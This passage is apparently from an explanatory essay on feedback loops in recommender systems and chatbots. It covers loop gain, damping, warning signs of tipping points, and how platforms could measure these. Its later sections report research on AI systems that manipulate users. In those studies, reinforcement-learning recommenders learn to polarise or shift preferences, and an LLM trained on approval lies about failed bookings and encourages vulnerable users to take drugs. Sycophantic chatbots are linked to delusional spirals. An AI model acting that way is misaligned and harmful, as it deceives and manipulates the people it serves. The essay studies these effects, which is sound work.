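where $g$ is the loop gain, all three signs can be calculated. Recovery time in the following table is the number of steps until a deviation has shrunk to 37% of its size. When the gain is close to 1, this is about $1/(1-g)$.

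| Loop gain | Recovery time in steps | Variance, if the noise has variance 1 | Final response to a lasting push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 50 | 100 |

The variance here measures how much the average opinion fluctuates over time, not how far apart people's opinions are. It can be low in a deeply polarized population and high in an unpolarized one whose opinions swing widely together.

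Recovery slows before a fold, but most of this warning comes late. In the one-line equation with reinforcement at 1.5, the fold lies at a push of about −0.21. The recovery time is 1.7 units with no push, 2.2 at a push of −0.1, and 7.6 at −0.2.

Short records make the change hard to measure. Researchers can estimate the gain from how closely each week's average opinion resembles the previous week's. With one year of weekly data, a true gain of 0.9 gives an estimate of about 0.83, with a standard error of about 0.06. At a true gain of 0.99, recovery takes nearly two years, so one year of data wouldn't cover a single recovery.

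*Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (Pananos, Bury and colleagues, 2017) analyzed tweets about the measles vaccine and measles-related Google searches from before and after the outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in 2014. Signs of slower recovery grew for several years before the outbreak and weakened afterwards. A model in which vaccination and disease influence each other predicted the same pattern near a tipping point. However, the population moved away from the supposed tipping point instead of crossing it, so we can't tell from the data whether the warning was correct. The feedback also involved disease and people's fear of it, not a recommender.

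Vaccario and colleagues describe work by Fontan and Altafini on how long European parties take to form a government. A parliament's frustration measures how far its alliances and rivalries are from a clean division into two blocs. The theory predicts that negotiation time grows as 1/(1 − frustration), and the two are significantly and positively correlated in the data. The formula resembles the one for recovery time, but in the underlying model it gives the level of commitment at which parties leave deadlock. The finding therefore supports a link between network structure and delay, but it doesn't support using slow recovery as a warning.

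Warning signs can also be false. In the earlier retraining example, memory made a loop with a gain of 0.5 settle as slowly as one with a gain of 0.95 and no memory. Variance may rise because an election campaign brings more dramatic news, even if the gain stays the same. The gain may also rise but stop at 0.95, short of the tipping point. Recovery also slows before a continuous pitchfork, so we can't tell from these signs whether a jump or a smooth change lies ahead.

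Variance can be less informative than recovery time about how close a system is to a tipping point. In the model of Pham and colleagues, polarization disappears once committed people lose interest quickly enough. If a contact between a centrist and a committed person wins over the centrist 70% of the time, the threshold in their equations is a rate of lost interest of 0.4. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.36 makes recovery take 7.5 times as long, but the variance in the share of centrists becomes only 3.6 times as large. The variance grows in proportion to the rate, even near the threshold, because random fluctuations weaken as fewer committed people remain.

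A single large shock can also push a system over the boundary without warning, because the system's recovery from small disturbances need not change beforehand. Studying past collapses doesn't solve this problem, because it can turn up false warning signs. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that sometimes collapsed purely by chance. Many of the runs that collapsed showed apparent warning signs, although the systems had not been approaching a threshold. Searching for warning signs before famous political upheavals would carry the same risk.

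Sensitivity to small inputs may be the most practical sign for a platform to monitor. The platform could repeat the same small change to its feed every few months, each time on a new random sample of users, and check whether the effect on their attitudes was growing. The treatment and control groups would experience the same news events, so a turbulent campaign would be less likely to cause a false alarm. To monitor the feedback between users as well, the platform would have to randomize whole communities.

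## Which parameters act as gain, and which as damping?

The models described so far use many names for the quantities that strengthen a feedback loop (gain) or weaken it (damping). In a linear loop, each quantity has a fixed role. In the other models, a parameter's role can depend on what else influences the user, the user's current opinion, and the age of the recommender's data.

### A linear loop with anchoring

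Suppose that a feed always shows a user content that is $G$ times as extreme as the user's present opinion. The next opinion is a weighted average of this content and the user's original opinion, which has weight $s$:

$$x_{t+1} = s\,x_0 + (1-s)\,G\,x_t$$

The loop gain is $(1-s)G$. If it is below 1, the opinion settles at

$$x_{\text{final}} = \frac{s}{1-(1-s)\,G}\;x_0$$

With an anchoring weight of 0.2, a feed that mirrors the user exactly ($G = 1$) leaves the opinion where it began. If the feed exaggerates by 10%, the final opinion is about 1.7 times the original, and at 20% it is 5 times the original. At 25%, the loop gain reaches 1, and the opinion grows without limit, by a fifth of its original size every round. With any stronger exaggeration, it grows exponentially.

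Amplification therefore increases smoothly, but ever more steeply, until it becomes runaway. The loop also settles more slowly near the threshold. Halving the remaining distance to the point where it settles takes about 5 rounds at 10% exaggeration and 17 at 20%. Doubling the anchoring weight to 0.4 reduces the multiplier at 20% exaggeration from 5 to 1.4 and raises the threshold from 25% to 67%.

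*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) uses a continuous-time model with many users and topics. For one user and one topic, the model's opinion equation gives the same final opinion as the loop above if the anchoring strength is $s/(1-s)$, which is 0.25 in the example. In this equation, the feed pulls the user toward whatever it shows, so a feed that never changes adds damping. Deviations then fade five times as fast as under a feed that mirrors the user. Personalization can therefore weaken damping even if the feed never shows anything more extreme than the user's own opinion.

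### The models compared

The table lists each model's threshold and the parameters that move it. The last row describes a recommender that plans ahead, weighing future engagement against penalties for polarization and other side effects.

| Model | What raises gain | What supplies damping | Critical ratio or value | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear loop with anchoring | Exaggeration by the feed | Anchoring | (1 − anchoring weight) × exaggeration factor = 1 | Runaway growth |
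| Saturating influence (Bizyaeva and colleagues) | Attention to others, dense contacts | Resistance to changing opinion | Reinforcement ÷ damping = 1 | Two resting opinions grow out of neutral, or the opinion jumps if attention rises with it |
| One user's interests (Jiang and colleagues) | Reinforcement per showing, frequent showing | None, unless users forget | Any positive net reinforcement | Interest grows without limit |
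| Matrix factorization (Kalimeris and colleagues) | The user's sensitivity | None, unless engineers add a penalty | Any positive sensitivity | Scores keep growing, ever more slowly |
| Anchored news reader (Rossi and colleagues) | Weight of articles | Anchoring, exploration | (Article weight ÷ anchoring weight) × (1 − 2 × chance of a contrary article) = size of original opinion | The user can end up on either side |
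| Retraining (Perdomo and colleagues) | Sensitivity of the data to the model, smoothness constant of the loss | Strong convexity, including penalties | Sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity = 1 | Convergence is no longer certain |
| Group discussion (Baumann and colleagues) | Controversialness, influence, contacts, replies | Fading of opinions | Product of the gain factors = 1 | The group leaves neutral, and homophily determines whether it splits |
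| Two-party legislature (Macy and colleagues) | Intolerance, party identity | Attraction between similar members | Separate values for splitting and reuniting | The parties split and may not reunite |
| Broadcast to an audience (Grünter and colleagues) | A more extreme recommendation, sensitivity to disagreement | Replacement of old opinions | Recommended position of 0.7835 at a sensitivity of 4 | A second resting opinion appears far from the target |
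| Voters with personal feeds (De Marzo and colleagues) | Personalization, the feed's memory, population size | Copying other people | A critical population size | Two lasting camps |
| Bounded confidence (Sîrbu and colleagues) | Algorithmic bias toward similar people | Tolerance | No formula | Several clusters instead of one |
| Planning recommender (Mariano and Frasca) | Weight on engagement | Penalties on polarization and strong recommendations | Engagement weight relative to the penalties | The best plan may let opinions grow without limit |

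### When susceptibility and speed count as gain

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a control-theory survey by De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), contains an example where making users easier to influence makes the loop faster but not stronger. Opinions lie between 0 and 1. The feed shows content at position 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at position 0 to everyone else, and each opinion moves toward the content by a fixed fraction of the distance, the influence rate. Two groups that start just above and just below 0.5 end up at opposite extremes at any positive influence rate.

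The influence rate starts to matter for the outcome when something else competes with the content. To see this, replace the abrupt switch at 0.5 with a smooth curve, so that a user with opinion $x$ sees content with an average position of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-0.5)}}$$

where $k$ is the sharpness of the ranking. Near the middle, a feed with a sharpness of 4 mirrors the user, and one with a sharpness of 8 shows content about twice as far from the middle as the user is. Without anchoring, opinions leave the middle when sharpness exceeds 4, whatever the influence rate. If users are anchored to an original opinion of 0.5, the critical sharpness is

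$$k_{\text{crit}} = 4\left(1 + \frac{\text{anchoring weight}}{\text{influence rate}}\right)$$

With an anchoring weight of 0.1, this value is 24 at an influence rate of 0.02, 8 at a rate of 0.1, and about 5.3 at a rate of 0.3. Susceptibility now acts as gain because it determines how much the content counts relative to the original opinion.

The speed of updating works in a similar way. If each update of a recommender reinforces a user's leaning by 1% and the user forgets 3% of it per day, the leaning fades with three updates a day but grows with four. In the basic retraining model, by contrast, all damping happens within a round of retraining, so more frequent rounds make a stable system settle sooner and an unstable one diverge sooner, but don't change the threshold.

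Contacts raise the gain in the model of Baumann and colleagues because each additional contact adds influence. In the broadcast model of Grünter and colleagues, the weight people put on their contacts does not change the value at which the second shared resting opinion appears. Once everybody agrees, contacts only repeat what each person already thinks, which slows the response to the recommendation.

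Accuracy is harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues found that taste drifted faster under a recommender given the user's exact interests than under those that had to learn them. But errors can cause another kind of instability. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) simulated people who chose items partly from recommendations, and trained the recommender on those choices. The loop produced mistaken recommendations, which made the same item's popularity vary widely from one run to the next. A more accurate recommender might make popularity more predictable while making each user's taste drift faster.

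### Damping that only slows the drift

Exploration has the least consistent effect. It reduces distortion for the anchored news reader. But a little exploration made taste drift faster under an accurate recommender in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, and exploration increased polarization in the model of Lin and colleagues.

Exploration may leave the camps in place even when it works as intended. De Pasquale and colleagues add exploration to their example by sometimes showing content from a random position. If this happens 20% of the time, a user on the upper side sees content with an average position of 0.9. As long as the user's opinion does not cross the middle, it fluctuates around 0.9 instead of approaching 1. Likewise, opinions on the lower side fluctuate around 0.1. In simulations of 100 users over 30 steps, more exploration reduced both polarization and engagement. De Pasquale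 and colleagues suggest that a platform could lose less engagement by choosing items that offer a new viewpoint but otherwise match the user's tastes.

New content can also either slow the drift or speed it up. Jiang and colleagues compared fixed stocks of between 10 and 10,000 items. Larger stocks slowed the drift under random choice and under the two recommenders that learned from clicks, because these had more items to try. Larger stocks sped up the drift under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge, because a larger stock contained items that reinforced interest more strongly. With 10,000 items, the drift under the slower of the two learning recommenders did not speed up within 5,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues expect that it eventually would, so an engineer who watched only those steps could wrongly conclude that the system was stable.

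Forgetting is a more dependable form of damping than noise, because it pulls users' interests back instead of pushing them in both directions. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) shows, in theory and in an experiment, that unbiased noise in users' interests does not remove the loop, but that the loop has an upper bound if users can lose interest in what they see.

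Penalties on a model's predictions damp retraining, but they also introduce an error. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* uses watch time as an example, since a platform displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them longer. Suppose a video would get one minute of watch time from its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds 0.9 minutes. Without a penalty, predicted and actual watch time both settle at 10 minutes. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared prediction, the prediction settles at 5 minutes and actual watch time at 5.5. The penalty removes almost half of the watch time, and the model keeps predicting half a minute too little.

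Other remedies act on only part of the loop. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) points out that a recommender that ignores past data has no data feedback but cannot learn from users. It proposes estimating how users would rate an item if their earlier feedback had not influenced whether it was shown. This can correct a recommender's estimates of users' interests, but it doesn't stop recommendations from changing those interests. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the user's interests drifted even when the recommender knew them exactly.

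### Why a small test can miss a distant outcome

A linear test gives the system a small push and measures how quickly the effect fades. This shows the gain at the present state, but the gain may differ in other states.

In the broadcast model, when everyone holds the recommended opinion, a small shared deviation shrinks each round by a factor equal to the weight people put on their contacts. If this weight is 0.5, the deviation halves every round, whether the platform recommends 0.7 or 0.9. The recommendation doesn't affect this rate because people respond most strongly when their opinion matches it, and the response curve is flat at its peak. But a second resting opinion appears once the recommendation passes a threshold of 0.7835. A platform that tested an audience at the recommended opinion would get the same reassuring result on both sides of this threshold.

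The abrupt switch in De Pasquale and colleagues' example is even more misleading. Everywhere except at 0.5, a small push fades at a rate that depends only on the influence rate, so users at 0.9 and 0.1 with the same feed both look completely stable. In Bizyaeva and colleagues' model, attention feedback can hide a distant resting opinion in the same way.

Some items can also have a high gain even when the average is low. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, the strength of feedback can differ between items. If the strength is 0.5 for half of a platform's videos and 1.2 for the other half, the average is 0.85, but predictions for the second half diverge.

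### How delay can turn correction into oscillation

The survey by De Pasquale and colleagues distinguishes several time scales. Platforms rank content within seconds or minutes, while opinions shift and creators decide to leave over weeks or months. For the fast scale, the survey describes a simple controller that raises the scores of items from any group below its exposure target. The increase equals the shortfall multiplied by a gain that the engineer chooses.

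The survey does not analyze what happens when a controller receives its measurements late, but a standard linear model shows the risk. Suppose that a platform wants political posts to make up a certain share of its feeds. Every day, it corrects a fixed fraction $c$ of the deviation that it measured $d$ days earlier:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - c\,e_{t-d}$$

Here $e_t$ is the deviation from the target on day $t$. With fresh measurements, a daily correction of 30% removes the deviation smoothly. If the measurements are a week old, any correction above about 21% makes the system unstable. At 30%, the platform keeps correcting an excess that has already disappeared, so the share swings above and below its target in cycles of about four weeks, each about 2.6 times as large as the last, until it reaches zero or some other limit. Corrections between about 5% and 21% also overshoot the target, but the share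 then settles.

Overcorrection can also happen without a delay. In the linear model of Jiang and colleagues, an interest swings back and forth across its resting point, farther each time, if each showing corrects it by more than twice its distance from that point.

Delay slows growth in a self-reinforcing loop but does not change the threshold at which growth begins. Suppose a leaning keeps 90% of its size each day and recommendations add another 20% of its present size. It grows by 10% a day and doubles in about seven days. If the recommendations instead respond to the leaning of a week earlier, doubling takes about 15 days. The threshold stays the same because a leaning that neither grows nor shrinks looks the same in old data as in new. Slower updating can therefore delay runaway reinforcement, but it can also destabilize corrections that rely on the same data.

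Models of groups without a recommender also produce oscillations. *The hipster effect* (2014) describes people who want to differ from the majority but learn its position late. Beyond a critical delay, they all switch sides at about the same time, find themselves in the majority again, and repeat the cycle. This transition is a Hopf bifurcation, in which a resting state loses stability and a regular oscillation appears, in this model growing continuously from the resting state. *Multi-topic belief formation through bifurcations over signed social networks* (2023) derives conditions for the same type of bifurcation in a model of beliefs about several topics that has no delay. It also notes that belief oscillations have received little attention in models or empirical studies of social systems.

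*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that a stable retraining loop follows a regular cycle if its environment does, as might happen when people watch different videos at weekends. A cycle in a platform's data therefore doesn't prove that the loop is unstable. To check whether the loop is causing the cycle, a platform can see whether the cycle's length changes with the retraining interval, which an outside rhythm would not explain.

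### What a platform could measure

Engineers set the exploration rate, the retraining interval and the penalties, and they can use their logs to measure the sharpness of the ranking and the supply of new items. The strength of users' responses is harder to measure.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that comparing two successive retraining steps gives the gain only if the environment stays the same. Suppose the gain is 0.9 and the stable part of the outcome is 1, so that a prediction of 9.0 becomes 9.1 and then 9.19. The second step, 0.09, is 0.9 times the first, 0.1. If an outside event raises the stable part by 2%, to 1.02, before the second step, the prediction reaches 9.21 instead. The estimated gain is then 1.1, which wrongly suggests that the loop is unstable.

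The paper's equations suggest a better test, because the difference between two models in the same environment does not depend on the stable part. A platform could divide its users at random into two groups and give each group its own model. If the true gain is 0.9 and the stable part is 1.02, models that predict 9.0 and 9.5 will predict 9.12 and 9.57 after retraining. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45, and dividing the new gap by the old one gives the correct gain of 0.9. The platform would have to train each model only on its own group's data and calculate the gain separately for different types of content. Noise would still make a gain just below 1 hard to distinguish from one just above it.

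Immediate influence is easier to test. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss performative power, a measure of how much a platform can steer people through its predictions. A platform could estimate part of it by moving the same items up or down for randomly chosen users and comparing what they do. This measures the response to one change in ranking, but not how much of it lasts.

Clicks can reveal something about lasting change if the user model is right. For a user who starts at neutral, the equations of Rossi and colleagues give

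$$\text{extra click rate} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{anchoring weight}}{\text{article weight}}\right)(\text{distortion})^2$$

The extra click rate is the aggregator's advantage over random choice, and distortion is how far personalization has moved the opinion. With equal weights, an extra click rate of 20 percentage points implies a distortion of about 0.45. This relationship does not depend on the amount of exploration, so a platform that halves the distortion through exploration always loses three quarters of the extra clicks. To use the formula, the platform needs to know the ratio of the two weights.

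Estimating anchoring requires following the same people for a long time. Mariano and Frasca note that its strength must be estimated from data and may change over time, and De Pasquale and colleagues list the difficulty of getting such data among the field's main obstacles. Jiang and colleagues add that a platform cannot observe interest directly and needs a reliable substitute. Bizyaeva and colleagues accept that attention to other people's opinions may be impossible to measure in social and political settings, and suggest assuming one value for everyone, with random variation. Attention may also rise as an election approaches, so an estimate from a quiet month could be too low for a campaign.

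A platform could distinguish anchoring from forgetting if it stopped recommending a topic to a random group of users and later offered them the same choice of items as everyone else. Under anchoring, their choices would move back toward their original tastes, whereas under forgetting they would move toward indifference. The test works only for people who had a clear preference before the platform began to influence them, and only if the platform recorded that preference. For someone who started out indifferent, both forms of damping lead back to indifference.

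## What changes when the optimizer is more capable?

Most of the recommenders described so far pick whatever should do best now. A more capable one could also predict how today's recommendation will change the user's responses next month, and plan for that. When AI systems take part in a discussion, greater capability could also strengthen the feedback, because better systems may follow one another's opinions more closely. Much of the evidence for both comes from simulations.

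### What a planner gains from extreme opinions

The planning recommender of Mariano and Frasca knows every user's opinion and how it responds to content. It chooses recommendations that minimize a cost added up over unlimited time. For one user and one topic, and leaving out one term, the cost at each moment is

$$-E\,x\,u + P\,x^2 + D\,(x-x_{\text{free}})^2 + R\,u^2$$

Here $x$ is the user's opinion, $u$ is the position of the recommended content, and $x_{\text{free}}$ is the opinion the user would settle at without the recommender's influence. The engagement weight, $E$, rewards content that agrees with the user, and the reward is larger if both are extreme. The other weights penalize polarization ($P$), deviation from $x_{\text{free}}$ ($D$), and strong recommendations ($R$). The polarization penalty applies to any opinion far from neutral, so it also covers one-sided radicalization.

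Suppose that the user would settle at neutral if left alone. For any given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is then $E/2R$ times that opinion, and the cost becomes $(P + D - E^2/4R)\,x^2$. An extreme opinion always costs the planner something if

$$P + D > \frac{E^2}{4R}$$

This is Mariano and Frasca's condition for a well-behaved problem, except for the omitted term. With an effort penalty of 1, the combined penalty on polarization and deviation must exceed 1 when the engagement weight is 2, and 4 when the weight is 4. Doubling the engagement weight therefore quadruples the required penalty. With many users and topics, the condition compares the largest engagement weight with the smallest penalties, so a single user with too large an engagement weight can violate it.

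The omitted term penalizes content far from the user's current opinion. If all users and topics have the same weights, this term never makes the condition stricter.

When the condition fails, instability is possible but not guaranteed. The condition covers only whether an extreme opinion can give the planner a positive net reward at a single moment, but the planner also has to keep the opinion there. If anchoring pulls the user toward neutral as strongly as content pulls the user toward itself, holding an opinion at $x$ takes content at $2x$. With an engagement weight of 2, an effort penalty of 1 and a combined penalty of 0.5 (half of what the condition requires), holding the opinion at $x$ adds $4x^2$ in engagement but subtracts $4x^2$ for effort and $0.5x^2$ for the combined penalty. The net reward is negative, so the best plan lets the opinion return to neutral.

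A more persuasive recommender changes the result even if the weights stay the same. If content pulls the user four times as strongly as anchoring does, content at $1.25x$ is enough to hold the opinion at $x$. Penalties and effort now total about $2.06x^2$, while engagement contributes $2.5x^2$. The net gain grows with the opinion, so the best plan pushes the opinion outward without limit. A combined penalty above 1 would have prevented this however persuasive the recommender became, so the condition is useful even though it is stricter than necessary.

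One of Mariano and Frasca's examples has ten users and two topics. Under the plan their method produces, the average opinion on the first topic eventually doubles every 1.4 units of time while the differences between users fade, so the population radicalizes on one side rather than polarizing. In another example, no best plan exists, because any plan can be slightly improved by letting the user return to neutral more slowly.

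Opinions grow without limit in the model partly because it is linear and puts no bound on how extreme the content can be. On a real platform, opinions would stop somewhere near the most extreme content available.

### Do recommenders learn to shift preferences?

A recommender system can learn to change its users even if engineers don't program it to. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a reward, and if later rewards count, training can lead it to change the user in ways that increase them.

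Whether a recommender annoys users now to get more clicks later can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose that a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article also annoys the user, which raises the chance of every later left-wing click by 3 percentage points. Showing one right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks now and adds 0.03 for each later left-wing recommendation, so it increases total clicks only if more than ten such recommendations follow. A recommender that plans over 30 steps can therefore get more clicks by showing a right-wing article early on, while one that looks only one step ahead would see only the immediate loss.

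In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a case much like this. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, and trained on five simulated users ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that content from the opposing side strengthens a user's own leaning.

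With left-wing and right-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their side. It then showed them mostly content from the opposing side in the second quarter and mostly content from their own side in the second half. It did not use this polarizing strategy on the centrist, on whom its recommendations had no such effect. The same pattern appeared with users it had not encountered in training.

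A much simpler recommender earned a similar reward. It recommended at random for the first ten steps, then kept recommending the source with the most clicks per showing. Polarizing users was therefore unnecessary for good performance, yet Q-learning learned to do it every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system. They used a form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy, so it would exploit even a small advantage. The larger neural systems that platforms use have no such guarantee, and might not learn this strategy or might learn a different one.

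*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted recommenders with ones that plan ahead. The simulated users choose more predictably when they hold certain preferences, which makes them easier to satisfy, so a recommender that plans ahead can gain by moving users toward those preferences. To measure the shift, the researchers valued the items each user chose according to the preferences the user started with and, separately, those the user would have developed under random recommendations.

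| Recommender | Engagement | Value under original preferences | Value under preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with a penalty on shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement 31% above the short-sighted recommender's, but users with their original preferences would have found the recommended items worthless. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but by less. When the researchers rewarded the planner for all three measures, it protected users' preferences far better than the short-sighted recommender did. This reduced the planner's engagement by 30%, to 8% below the short-sighted recommender's.

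The same ability to look ahead increased the shift under one objective and reduced it under another, which is evidence for both sides of the argument about capability. Neither simulation shows how large the effect would be in real people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing response into their model, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which shifting preferences helps a planner meet its objective.

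### When only a few users are vulnerable

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write content for one person instead of choosing from existing items. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when such a model is trained on users' approval. In the experiments, other language models played the users and rated replies from Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. After each round, Llama was trained on these ratings before the next round began.

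Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs when those users would reward the encouragement. Approval that users gave for the wrong reasons was enough to produce this behavior. It didn't take much planning, since the conversations had only one or two exchanges.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in a therapy-like setting responsive to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to identify them from cues in their background and treated everyone else normally. If the share of harmful replies to these vulnerable users rose from zero to 100%, the share across all users would rise by only 2 percentage points. A system that adapts more finely to individuals can therefore create a high loop gain for a few people while the average gain stays low.

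We don't know how many real users resemble the simulated ones. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority would matter, because the model identified small minorities in the simulation.

### Feedback loops between a person and a chatbot

A chatbot and its user respond to each other, so a conversation is a feedback loop even if the model never retrains. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, measured this loop in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. A language model labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers estimated how strongly a delusional message affected later ones and how quickly the effect faded.

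| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Strength is in log-odds, so a value of 1.25 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 3.5. For a typical participant with no other recent influence, that would raise the chance from about 5% to 15%. The half-life is measured in the turns of whoever is being influenced.

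These are unusually direct estimates of gain and damping. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The largest total influence over the conversations was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Making the chatbot less consistent with its earlier messages may therefore add more damping than making it less responsive to the user.

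A model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the data much worse. That supports a two-way loop, but the evidence is correlational. Something outside the conversation could have influenced both the user and the chatbot, and testing this with an experiment that encouraged delusions would be unethical. All 19 people had already been harmed or attracted attention, so the estimates don't show how often an ordinary user would enter such a loop.

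*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a plausible cause of the loop, but this figure alone doesn't establish that.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a chatbot talking with a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Restricting the chatbot to facts made runaway belief less common but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose facts that confirmed the user's suspicion. For example, suppose a user gives an idea a 1% chance and then hears ten true facts, each of which would double the odds if it were picked at random from the evidence. A user who assumes the facts were picked at random ends up at 91%, even if the chatbot left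 out a hundred facts on the other side.

The claim that more capable chatbots would strengthen such loops is an extrapolation. They could find more convincing confirmation, but they could also notice a developing delusion earlier and find the fact most likely to correct it. The outcome depends on what their training rewards.

### How closely AI agents follow a majority

AI agents are language models that act with some independence, and many of them may soon discuss and decide things with one another. In such a group, the gain depends on how strongly each agent responds to the others' opinions. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured this response for ten language models. (Two of them also wrote the voter model with personalized feeds described earlier.)

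Each agent held one of two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". The simulation repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions, and asked which one it wanted to support. For nearly all models, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

where $m$ is the first opinion's share minus the second's, and $\beta$ is the majority force. At a majority force of zero, agents choose at random. The stronger the force, the more reliably they join even a slight majority.

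Near an even split, the majority force equals the loop gain, so its critical value is 1. Above 1, the group leaves the even split through the same continuous pitchfork bifurcation as in the one-line equation. At a majority force of 1.5, for example, a large group settles at about 93% to 7%.

Complete agreement takes a stronger majority force. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the majority force. At $\beta = 2$, this probability is 1.8%, or about one dissenter in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. To have about one dissenter or fewer, a group of $N$ agents needs a majority force of at least $\frac{1}{2}\ln N$.

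For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues defined the critical group size as the size at which this force falls below the level needed for complete agreement. They estimated critical sizes of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, all models from 2024. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still above that level in groups of 1,000, the largest they tested. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had larger critical sizes, and the researchers describe the growth in critical size with score as exponential.

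In the voter model, large populations polarized more easily because an early lead was smaller, but here large groups fail to agree because each agent responds less to a majority of a given size. Itkin (2026) examined why in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*. Agents could detect a three-to-one majority in a group of any size, but some models became worse at detecting a slight majority as the list grew. When Itkin added the count for each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling with group size. Adding the counts also made the prompt longer, but a separate test that asked only which opinion was more common supported the same explanation.

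Itkin defined the critical size differently, as the point where the majority force falls to 1 and no lasting majority can form. The two sets of figures therefore answer different questions:

| Model | Largest group that agrees completely | Largest group with a lasting majority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 30 (version 3) | 1,600 (version 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 | 1,600 |
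| DeepSeek-chat | not estimated | no limit found |
| GLM-5.2 | not estimated | no limit found |
| Opus 4.8 | not estimated | no limit found |

Itkin warns that the test overestimates the majority force in small groups, so the exact sizes in the last column are uncertain. The difference between models with a limit and those without one is more certain.

A group with "no limit" on its size may still not become unanimous. DeepSeek-chat had a majority force of about 1.9 at every group size. A large group would settle with about 97% of agents on one side and 3% on the other, and by the stricter criterion, only groups of up to about 45 agents would readily agree completely. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 detected the majority perfectly, so they had no limit by either criterion in these tests.

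The newer results support the claim that capability can raise the gain, but they also suggest an easier way to raise it. Displaying a running count of votes or likes could have the same effect on a weaker model as replacing it with a better one. A platform could hide the count to reduce herding among agents.

Applying these results to political questions requires a further extrapolation, because the opinions in the experiments had no content and agents had no reason to prefer either. When De Marzo and colleagues named the opinions "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes", and the formula no longer fitted. On real issues, a preference that all copies of a model share may matter more than the majority force, because it constantly pushes the whole group in one direction.

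### Groups of people and AI agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested groups that mixed real people with AI agents. In groups of 24, participants repeatedly described the same abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers paired them at random and then showed them their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Participants didn't know whether a partner was human. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions.

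Without AI agents, consensus reached 0.695. When three of the 24 participants (12.5%) were agents, it rose to about 0.75. It then fell to about 0.53 with one third agents and 0.59 with half, and rose to 0.725 with 75%.

The descriptions in the two strong forms of consensus were very different. With few agents, they mostly compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, whereas with 75% agents they listed triangles and squares. When agents made up at least one third of the group, people moved further toward the agents' initial way of describing the shape than the agents moved toward people's. When agents were in the majority, people also agreed less with the group's final description, although they had adopted it.

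Agents had disproportionate influence because they started out close together and changed little from round to round. Chen and colleagues tested this in groups where one third of the members were agents, by replacing the agents' model, which had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), with one that had 7 billion. Consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725 with the smaller model, because the agents were less consistent and people converged among themselves. The more capable agents had more influence and disrupted the group more.

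Stubbornness had a similar effect to capability. When the researchers instructed the agents to keep to their own descriptions, consensus fell by a further 10%, and the ratio of the agents' influence on the underlying concepts to their influence on wording more than doubled. Instructing the agents to adopt their partners' descriptions reduced this ratio by 43% but did not significantly change consensus.

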